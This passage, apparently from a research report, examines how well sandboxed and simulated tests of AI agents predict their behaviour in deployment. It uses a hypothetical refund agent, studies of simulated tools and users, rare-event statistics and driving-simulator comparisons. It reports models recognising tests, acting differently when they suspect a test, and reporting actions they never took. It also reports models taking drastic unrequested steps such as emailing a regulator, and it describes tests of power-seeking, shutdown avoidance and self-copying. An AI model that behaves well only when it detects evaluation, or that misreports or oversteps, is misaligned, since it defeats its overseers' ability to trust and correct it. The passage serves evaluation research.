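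If the retailer also knew that K recognises 90% of the conversations, it could in principle work out K's rate when it suspects nothing: (1.3% − 0.9 × 1.0%) ÷ 0.1 = 4%. But dividing by 0.1 makes the sampling error ten times as large. With 4,000 conversations in each condition, the estimate for K would be 4% give or take 4.5 points, which is too imprecise to use. The same calculation for L, which recognises only 20% of the conversations, gives 2% give or take 0.5 points. The retailer would therefore gain more from making its sandbox harder to recognise than from correcting the results afterwards.

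## How simulated tools and users change an agent's behaviour

An agent that doesn't suspect it is being tested can still behave differently in a sandbox than in deployment, because its next step depends on what the tools and the user send back. If a retailer's refund tool returns an error, the agent might try again, check the order or hand the case to a person. In a sandbox where the tool never fails, the retailer can't learn that its agent sometimes retries after an error and pays the refund twice.

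### Imitating the tools

What a tool should return depends on more than the conversation. An order lookup, for example, depends on a database that other people may have changed in the meantime. Williams and colleagues note that a coding agent can make hundreds of calls that read or change such outside state, and that rebuilding this state exactly may be impractical. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems would avoid that problem, but it could cause the leaks and damage that the developer is trying to predict.

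A second language model can write the tools' replies instead. Ruan and colleagues did this in ToolEmu (2023 to 2024), an early sandbox for finding risky behaviour in agents. OpenAI extended the idea to coding work by its own staff. It took about 120,000 sessions that GPT-5.4 had handled and had GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redo the last turn. GPT-5.4 imitated the tools, with four aids:

- **The original session.** A repeated call can get its original reply, and a similar call a similar one. The record also contains temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
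- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on this copy and return the real output.
- **A store of past tool calls and replies.** These come from other sessions and show what a tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

The retailer could do something similar with an old conversation, a copy of that day's order database, a log of the payment system's replies and a read-only link to the courier's tracking page.

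The original session is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one. This is a serious weakness, because those are the cases the developer most wants to know about.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time, so it could spot poor simulations. With all four, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might be better at telling the endings apart.

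### Realistic replies and realistic rates

A simulator can pass this test and still give the wrong misbehaviour rate. Suppose that in 1% of real refund conversations the payment system pays the customer and then times out, and that the agent pays again in half of those cases. The agent then pays twice in 50 of every 10,000 real conversations. A simulator that never simulates a time-out, but is otherwise perfect, gives a rate of zero. Even an ideal judge could identify the real conversation only in the 1% of pairs with a time-out, and would have to guess in the rest. It would mistake the simulated conversation for the real one 49.5% of the time, the same figure OpenAI reports.

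As with driving simulators, a realistic simulation does not guarantee that an agent will behave as it would in deployment. Conversely, a flaw such as a wrongly formatted date might give away every simulated conversation without changing anything the agent does.

In a separate test, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions in simulation and compared the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the two rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other. This is encouraging, but if the error bars are wide, the rates could still differ substantially. The test is also the easiest case for the simulator, because a model redoing its own work will often repeat tool calls whose real replies are on record. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study gives no real rates for GPT-5.5 to check this against.

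Ordinary code can also imitate tools. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to real services, including the office platform Lark, and had a language model write programs that reproduce the replies. A program can keep track of changes reliably, so a meeting that the agent adds to a calendar is still there ten calls later. But comparing the program's replies with the real service's again tests only realism, not whether agents behave the same way with both.

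*Gecko* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect on results. A language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It correctly identified 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both. For an agent that succeeds in 60% of tasks, simulated tools would lower the reported success rate by about 3 percentage points. This difference is a systematic offset if the judge misses successes equally often for every agent.

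### Imitating the customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, attempted each of 165 retail and airline tasks three times with these people and succeeded 63.6% of the time. When 31 language models played the same customers, its success rate was as high as 77.8%. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

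Real customers gave the agent less information than GPT-4o did when it simulated a customer. About 29% of real customers' messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.

Yet the models that wrote most like people did not always give the most accurate success rates. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity of style. But when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 imitated customers' reactions to mistakes much better, but its average difference was 17.2 points.

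Telling a model to act more like a person may not help. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks, but the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The trial was small and tested only one set of instructions on 50 tasks.

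In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success with real people on hard tasks and overestimate it on easier ones. They chose 18 retail tasks according to how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with simulated customers, from never to always. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% of attempts at the tasks it had passed three times out of five.

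Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, and any later success will then look like improvement. The selection of tasks explains the drop on the moderate tasks less well, because a result of three out of five is about as likely to be too low as too high.

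Across all difficulty levels, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts with American users. The average with simulated users was 50% by design, so the overall gap was small, but the errors on particular kinds of task were large. A retailer whose customers bring mostly moderate tasks could get a much worse forecast than the overall figures suggest.

The gap was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded in 39.4% of attempts with the first group and 50.6% with the second. Scores also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two suppliers that tested equally good agents with different simulated customers could therefore publish scores about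 9 points apart.

Neither study shows whether simulated customers would rank agents correctly, because only one agent talked to people in each. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence on four chat models that used no tools. In that study, 530 people talked to all four models, and GPT-4o then played each person using that person's profile. The simulated conversations produced the same overall order of preference as the real ones. When GPT-4o only read and judged conversations, it swapped the top two models, which people had rated almost equally.

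GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual preferences. After holding the conversations itself while playing a particular person, it picked that person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Similarly, in the driving research, simulators reproduced differences between averages better than differences between individuals.

A correct ranking by preference is also weak evidence of how the models behave with real people. The simulated users were far more sycophantic (full of praise and quick to agree) than real people, scoring 3.41 on a ten-point scale compared with 1.18. The chat models were also more sycophantic with simulated users than with real people. When a real person flattered the model, its next reply tended to be more sycophantic, but when a simulated user did so, the next reply tended to be less sycophantic. A developer that used simulated users to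 study whether flattery builds up over a long conversation could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

### More realistic scenarios and misbehaviour

There is direct evidence that misbehaviour depends on an interaction between the model and the simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes a modified version of Petri, the tool that UK AISI used in its sabotage tests. The model playing the user and tools drafted several versions of each step, revised them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and continued with the one that looked most like real use.

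Concerning behaviour then rose in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell in GPT-5.5. Test awareness is unlikely to explain the fall. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested even in the original scenarios, and a model that behaves well because it notices tests should behave worse when they become harder to notice.

A better explanation is that realism changed what happened in the scenarios. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had largely been drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing and couldn't reach a responsible person. The realistic scenarios no longer created that situation, but placed harmful requests inside routine work and built up to them gradually. Sonnet 4.6 often complied with these requests.

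The realistic scenarios also strayed further from their original purpose, especially for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's fall persisted in the scenarios that didn't stray. A developer comparing GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 4.6 could therefore measure a very different gap between the two models depending on which version of Petri it used, even if neither model ever recognised a test.

### Missing permissions and failing services

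Simulated tools often work more reliably than real ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests agents on 36 real tool servers, which sometimes return temporary errors or reject calls because the agent has made too many. Testing on real servers is practical when the tasks can't do harm. Otherwise, researchers have to add such faults to the sandbox.

Missing permissions seem to affect different models in broadly similar ways. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) used a real file system and database to create nine kinds of fault, including denied permissions and locked databases. How an agent failed, for example by inventing an answer or admitting that it had none, depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. This suggests that adding these faults to a sandbox would shift different models' behaviour by a similar, large amount, although the shift could still depend partly on the model.

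Models differ more clearly in how much failing services affect them. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of calls fail or respond slowly, and ran three models three times on each task. The chance of at least one success in three runs hardly changed, but the chance of succeeding all three times fell sharply. That drop was nearly twice as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for GLM-5-Turbo. The difference between models would probably be smaller for a retailer whose services rarely fail.

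The kind of tool failure may also matter, but the evidence is weak. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports success rates of 98.75% when tools timed out and 93.75% when they rejected calls for exceeding a limit. If the researchers divided their 320 runs equally among four conditions, one run out of 80 failed in the first case and five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The most dangerous fault for a refund agent is a call that fails after it has taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents under faults of this general kind. On a task that involved activating a customer's account, an ordinary agent's success rate fell from 92% at a low fault level to 64% at a high one, while an agent whose scaffold verified its calls succeeded every time. On an invoice task, the ordinary agent still succeeded 96% of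 the time at the high fault level. So the benefit of verification depends on the task, and a sandbox with few faults would hide most of it.

Planning the same faults for every agent doesn't ensure that every agent encounters them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) removed a tool in one set of trials, but the agent tried to use it in only 71% of them. An agent that seldom uses the refund tool will look robust to refund errors, so the retailer should also report the success rate among runs where the fault occurred.

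### Colleagues, interruptions and long sessions

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a sandbox built from a real attempt at a long job. GPT-6.1 Sol managed two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. It had a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it made two. Ahmed and Khalil then simulated the first two shifts, with a language model playing the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

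At first, the language model made the job too easy. In one early trial, an agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes, and the untested design worked every time. The simulated workers were also too competent. The real workers had made mistakes such as misreading an instruction, roughly one every two hours and three every four hours. The nine mistakes the language model chose were all late reports or detours of a few minutes. Ahmed and Khalil therefore had a separate program decide at random when a worker made a mistake and what kind, using rates close to those they had counted in Cairo.

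Every final trial included mistakes by other people, so the scores don't show how much those mistakes lowered each agent's performance. The evidence on interruptions is a single incident. On the last afternoon in Cairo, the model's provider ran out of capacity, and the agent went silent before telling the workers when to leave for the delivery address. Neither finding is enough to estimate an offset or an interaction.

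Ahmed and Khalil did find a large interaction with the information an agent receives. They gave some agents a one-page note, like one a previous manager might leave, explaining where to buy parts and who could wire them. The table shows the average number of lamps delivered.

| Agent | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Opus 5.5 did better without the note and Sol did better with it. Ahmed and Khalil wrote the note around Sol's mistakes, which probably exaggerates the reversal, and they ran Sol only five times in each condition. Still, many companies give agents notes from earlier work, so a sandbox without them could favour the wrong agent.

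*Memphis* also includes a mathematical result that helps explain why the same simulator can be accurate for one agent and inaccurate for another. For an agent that takes H steps:

|real average score − simulated average score| ≤ R × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H)

R is the highest possible score. Each e is the simulator's average error at one step, over the situations that this particular agent reaches in the real world. The error in each situation is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event that could come next. If one refund agent always checks the courier's tracking page and another never does, a badly simulated tracking page can distort the first agent's score without affecting the second's.

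The formula also shows why long sessions are hard to simulate. For a misbehaviour rate, R is 1, so an error of 0.1% at every step could make the simulated rate wrong by up to 2 percentage points after 20 steps and 20 points after 200. These are worst cases, and the error in the rate may be much smaller, but these bounds are far too large to support a claim that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

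There is some evidence that scenario length affects models differently. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' longer, more realistic scenarios, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken. But those scenarios were also subtler, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

### What the refund sandbox has to reproduce

The retailer needs to reproduce only part of its shop, and which part depends on what it wants to measure. Suppose it is choosing between two models, Q and S, and first wants to know how often each pays a customer twice. In the real shop, the payment system pays and then times out in 1% of refunds. When that happens, Q pays again 20% of the time and S 60% of the time.

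| Double payments per 10,000 refunds | Model Q | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without time-outs | 0 | 0 |
| Sandbox with time-outs in 10% of refunds | 200 | 600 |
| Sandbox with time-outs in 1% of refunds | 20 | 60 |
| Real shop | 20 | 60 |

The retailer only has to simulate time-outs to rank the models, but it has to match their real frequency to predict the rate directly. In both cases, the order database must show that the first payment went through. Otherwise, an agent that checks before retrying will find no payment, pay again, and look as careless as one that never checks. How politely the customers write probably matters little here.

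The customers matter most for forbidden refunds. Suppose everyone who asks for one either keeps arguing or tells a false story. Q gives in to 2% of those who argue and 0.2% of those who lie, while S gives in to 0.5% and 1%. If the sandbox has equal numbers of each, Q grants 110 forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests and S grants 75, so S looks safer. But if 80% of the real customers lie, S grants more than Q in deployment, 90 per 10,000 compared with 56.

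The sandbox included both kinds of customer, but in the wrong proportions, which made the ranking wrong. The retailer could estimate the real proportions from last month's conversations. It would find the arguments easily, but it might discover some of the lies only when an empty parcel came back, so counting too early would miss some liars and make S look safer than it is.

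## Rare events and actions too dangerous to test

Even a perfectly realistic sandbox can miss very rare misbehaviour, because a test covers far fewer conversations than deployment does. It also can't show what an agent does when it has a real opportunity to cause serious harm, because a developer can't safely run that test.

### What a clean test run rules out

Suppose the retailer runs its agent on 1,000 sandbox conversations and counts no forbidden refunds. If the agent pays one with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

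(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, three times the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000. The retailer would need about 3,000 clean conversations to show that the agent is below the limit.

An agent whose true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, will usually fail that test, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a forbidden refund. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer. With 20,000 conversations, the retailer could accept up to 12 forbidden refunds at the same level of confidence, and this agent would pass 79% of the time.

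The 3/n rule also assumes that the conversations are a random sample. If the retailer wrote 20 scenarios and ran each one 50 times, it has 1,000 clean conversations but may have learned about only 20 situations. In the worst case, where the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, up to 14% of the situations customers bring could still cause a failure. A grader that misses half of all forbidden refunds doubles the bound, from 0.3% to 0.6%. The bound also applies only to the sandbox and doesn't account for differences between the sandbox and the shop.

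Large services need far longer tests to detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a sample of 1 million conversations misses it is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. A developer would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events never observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

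### OpenAI's detection threshold

Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 items sampled from real use of GPT-5.4 after its release. Before they looked at the real conversations, they set a rule that assumed the audit would reliably find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each kind. The resulting threshold is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, misbehaviour would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 items, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

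The audit found nothing new, but in a service giving 100 million replies a day, misbehaviour just below the threshold would happen almost 3,000 times a day. The threshold also applies to a check on a model already in use. Before release, replaying the same number of old conversations could reach that threshold only for misbehaviour that those conversations can bring out.

The calculation's weakest assumption is perfect recall, meaning that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten times. If the audit detected only half of the cases and still required ten detections, the threshold would double to about 1 in 17,500. If it could not detect the behaviour at all, no sample would be large enough. The only evidence on recall comes from calculator hacking, which is much more common than the threshold. Even at GPT-5.2's rate, it would appear about 77 times in a sample of 700,000.

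### Testing risky cases more often

A random sample spends most of its effort on conversations where nothing goes wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the risky ones and then correcting for the choice. Suppose 1% of the retailer's customers claim that an earlier refund never arrived. In a test of 10,000 conversations, the retailer gives the agent 5,000 of these and 5,000 ordinary ones. The agent pays a forbidden refund in 50 of the risky conversations (1%) and in none of the others. Weighting each group by its real share gives

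0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.01%

or 1 in 10,000. A random sample of the same size would have contained about one failure, far too few for a good estimate. However, 5,000 clean ordinary conversations still allow a rate of 0.06% among ordinary customers, six times the estimate. Oversampling measures a known risk more precisely, but does little to rule out failures where the retailer didn't expect them.

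A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can also fail in a small fraction of its answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. They first had each model answer each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

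| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the automated judge could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. But the same judge flagged an answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't explain the high figures for the Llama models unless their answers are much easier to misjudge.

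Repeated sampling also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more in samples of over 1,000 answers per request. A small test can therefore rank two models wrongly for use at scale, even with identical requests and a perfect environment. The number of requests that ever produce a harmful answer is the more useful measure when one such answer is enough to do the damage, and the average rate is more useful when the damage adds up.

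Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They altered each model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each is 1,000 times less likely from the original model, the estimate for the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a developer who sampled the original model 500 times would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

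The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. This check works only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues also report probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the unsafe version rarely fails in some of the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the refund agent pays half of its forbidden refunds because a customer pleads and half because it misreads a date, and its unsafe version gives in to pleading but reads dates well. The estimate will usually leave out the refunds caused by misread dates. The developer will see many failures and a stable estimate, with no sign that half the risk is missing. On the rare occasions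 when the unsafe version does misread a date, that conversation gets an enormous weight and the estimate jumps.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model, not an unsafe version of it, and allocates more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that look likely to lead to the rare event. This still requires a way to tell early which answers are worth pursuing.

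None of this transfers easily to agents. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason first, and their method needs access to the model's parameters, which the retailer doesn't have. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights from every turn. If the unsafe version made each of an agent's 200 steps 10% more likely, the whole session's weight would be about one 190-millionth, so a handful of unusual sessions could determine the result.

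### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Another approach is to measure how risk grows within a small test and project the trend. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most requests. They measured how the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises as the set gets larger.

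Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (1 in 460), and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1 in 60). In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, which makes the forecast sensitive to a few unusual requests.

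They tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. A tendency to overestimate is useful in a safety test, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

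Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, which are closer to what an agent developer wants to know. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Using test sets in which the model never chose the misaligned answer, they forecast how many sets of instructions would lead it to do so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11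 on average, and those from the simpler method by a factor of more than 10,000. A developer could use forecasts as accurate as theirs as a warning that a problem will probably appear at scale, but not to show that an agent is below a limit. A model may also choose differently when it acts than when it answers a multiple-choice question.

Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. The method also assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source, and rewording alone can break that assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 requests, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

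A test with many rewrites can partly allow for this. Angell and colleagues measured the risk on 30% of the 7,725 rewrites and could accurately predict the worst cases in the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request in the second group closely resembled requests in the first. Real users will also bring requests on topics the test never covered.

### Why every test has to be safe

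A developer testing an agent it doesn't yet trust has to limit the harm the agent can do, but a deployed agent has to be able to affect the world to be useful. This difference remains even if the sandbox is very realistic. An agent that would cause serious harm if it had the chance, and could tell when it did, could produce the same test results as a safe agent and still behave badly in deployment.

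An AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test directly whether it will. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

The 3/n rule bounds the rate of misbehaviour only in the kind of situation that the test samples, and a safe test contains no situations in which serious harm is possible. Even a million clean runs therefore provide no evidence about how the model behaves when serious harm is possible, unless the developer has a separate reason to think that it behaves the same way in both cases.

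A low average rate of recognising tests is only partly reassuring. If the agent correctly identifies 1 real conversation in 10,000 as real, the effect on the overall rate of forbidden refunds is tiny, but one such conversation could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

This argument shows what safe tests can't rule out, but it isn't evidence that any existing model behaves this way. It applies to misbehaviour that depends on the consequences the model predicts, and much less to ordinary mistakes. An agent that pays a customer twice because it didn't check the first payment will do so whether or not the money is real.

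*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that an AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and a deployer has some control over these. If the payment system refuses any refund above $50, the agent never gets the chance to empty the retailer's account. The retailer could start with a limit of $5 and raise it as the agent's record with real money grows. But each increase still means extrapolating from smaller harms to larger ones, and the retailer can't keep the limit low forever if the agent is useful because of its wide powers.

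### A fake evaluation and a fake deployment

Safety researchers have considered testing directly whether a model behaves differently when it thinks a situation is real. A developer builds two safe environments, a "fake evaluation" that looks like an ordinary test and a "fake deployment" that looks like real use. If the model behaves worse in the fake deployment, the developer has found a serious problem without putting anyone at risk.

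A difference in the model's behaviour between the two environments is strong evidence of a problem, but equally good behaviour in both is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Both environments have to be safe, so both are really evaluations. A capable model might recognise this and behave well in them, and still behave badly in a true deployment.

One reply is to make the two fake environments easier to tell apart than a real evaluation is from a real deployment. If the model can't distinguish the fake environments, it presumably can't distinguish the real ones. This reasoning works only if the developer knows how hard it is to tell real evaluations from deployment, and a single overlooked difference between its tests and real use could make that trivial. The developer can't find out from the model's behaviour in deployment without deploying it first.

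A second proposal has trusted experts try to tell real evaluations from real deployments, with help from AI models that the developer already trusts. These experts can safely look at both. If they try hard and can't tell which is which, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. The developer can also fix each difference the experts find and ask them to try again.

This reply is more convincing because it uses the real comparison rather than a substitute. Its weakness is that it generalises from people to models, which may notice patterns in text that people overlook. The result also provides little evidence about a model much more capable than the experts. Today's tests are also far from passing. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests, so experts would probably spot most of them too. Replayed conversations are harder to recognise, but they don't create new opportunities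 for serious harm.

### Simulators and crash records

Driving researchers have a similar problem because they cannot ask volunteers to crash real cars to validate a simulated crash. They can test people in a simulator and then track who later crashes on the road, but Caffò and colleagues noted that few have done so.

Hoffman and McDowd (2010), in *Simulator driving performance predicts accident reports five years later*, followed 114 older adults who had driven a simple simulator. Those who drove badly in the simulator were significantly more likely to have an accident that was at least partly their fault during the next five years. However, simulator performance was not associated with the accidents participants reported from the previous three years. With a sample this small, chance could account for much of either result.

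The largest study, *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), avoids that problem. It covers 16,914 new drivers under 25 in Ohio who took a virtual driving test at the licensing office, and it links their test results to later police reports of crashes. The table shows each group's crash risk compared with the average.

| Group | Crash risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No issues in the virtual test | 10% lower | 13% to 6% lower |
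| Major issues with dangerous behaviour in the virtual test | 11% higher | 1% to 22% higher |
| Licensed at age 18 | 16% higher | 6% to 27% higher |

The virtual test put the groups in the right order, but their crash rates differed only slightly. If 100 average new drivers had 10 crashes, 100 drivers from the best group would have about 9 and 100 from the worst group about 11. The test could help an authority decide whom to offer extra training, but it would be a poor basis for refusing anyone a licence.

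The true relationship may be stronger than these figures suggest. All of the drivers had passed the ordinary road test on the same day, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose researchers led the study. The worst drivers had presumably failed and were therefore missing from the data. The same will happen with agents, because developers won't deploy models that perform very badly in the sandbox, and those that are deployed will be harder to tell apart.

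The study also compared crashes over time rather than distance driven, so a group that drove more would look more dangerous. The researchers call for research on how risk varies with exposure. One of them invented a virtual driving test of this kind and part-owns the company that sells the technology, which is a reason to want independent replication.

### What a record of agent incidents would need

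An equivalent study of agents would link each model's sandbox results to its later incidents. The Ohio researchers could make such a link for drivers because every driver had a licence and police recorded crashes in a standard way. Incident records for agents would have to identify the exact model, scaffold, instructions and permissions, since a change to any of them can change the agent's behaviour. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity.

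The reports should come from a source other than the agents, which sometimes misreport what their tools did. A retailer should take its count from the payment system. Self-reports can also skew studies of people. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator*, a pilot study that relied on 27 drivers' own accounts of their traffic offences, warns that such accounts typically make associations look stronger than official records do.

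A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure. The trial described in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* will use a phone app to measure new drivers' crash risk by how often they brake hard per 100 miles. This accounts for distance and doesn't require waiting for crashes. The retailer could count the refunds its payment system blocked per 1,000 requests, separately for each kind of request. It would still have to check that agents with higher rates of blocked refunds also cause more real losses.

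Studies can collect incidents much faster for agents than for drivers. A study of two equal groups would need about 700 crashes to detect a difference as small as the one between Ohio's best and worst groups. If two agents cause an incident in roughly 1 in 10,000 conversations, together they would cause 700 incidents in about 7 million conversations, which a large service could handle in days.

But this would show only which of those two agents is safer. Researchers need many models to find out whether sandbox scores predict incidents in general, and no company has anywhere near 16,914. With ten models, the correlation between sandbox scores and incident rates would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant. Companies would therefore have to pool their records, including sandbox results they now keep private.

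Even a complete record would be of little use for harms that must never happen. Crash records are informative because tens of thousands of drivers had enough crashes to count. A record of catastrophes would be empty until the first one happened, and an empty record of n deployments would again be consistent with a rate of up to 3/n.

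## Converting a sandbox score into a deployment estimate

A sandbox that gives the wrong rate can still be useful if its error is predictable. If every earlier agent paid forbidden refunds half as often in the shop as in the sandbox, the retailer can halve the next agent's sandbox rate to estimate its rate with real customers. This correction, called calibration, requires past agents with results from both settings, and it works only while the relationship between the two rates stays the same.

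### A conversion factor for motion sickness

*Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* (Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simulator could be used to study carsickness in self-driving cars. The same 25 people rode as passengers in a real car on an airfield and in a moving simulator that recreated the route. They solved Sudoku puzzles and every 30 seconds rated how ill they felt, while smooth driving alternated with slaloms and stop-and-go driving.

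People began to feel sick after about the same time in the simulator and the car, and their sickness varied similarly with driving style, but it was more severe in the car. Talsma and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's motion software, which scaled forward acceleration to 70% and sideways acceleration to 50%. They suggest that simulator results may apply to real cars if they are multiplied by a conversion factor. This factor probably depends on the simulator and its motion settings, so a laboratory that changed those settings would probably need a new one.

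Such a factor would predict the average passenger's sickness better than any one person's. The correlation between people's overall sickness in the simulator and in the car was 0.57, so simulator scores explain only about a third of the variation in car scores. Knowing someone's simulator score narrows the range of their likely car scores by about 18%.

### OpenAI's conversion formula

Williams and colleagues used a more flexible formula to convert failure rates on OpenAI's hard prompts into rates in ChatGPT:

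log(real rate) = a × log(test rate) + b

The values of a and b were fitted separately for each kind of forbidden content, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If a is 1, the deployment rate is a fixed fraction of the test rate, and if a is 0, the test result does not affect the forecast.

For violent content, the published rates give an a of about 0.40, and the formula becomes

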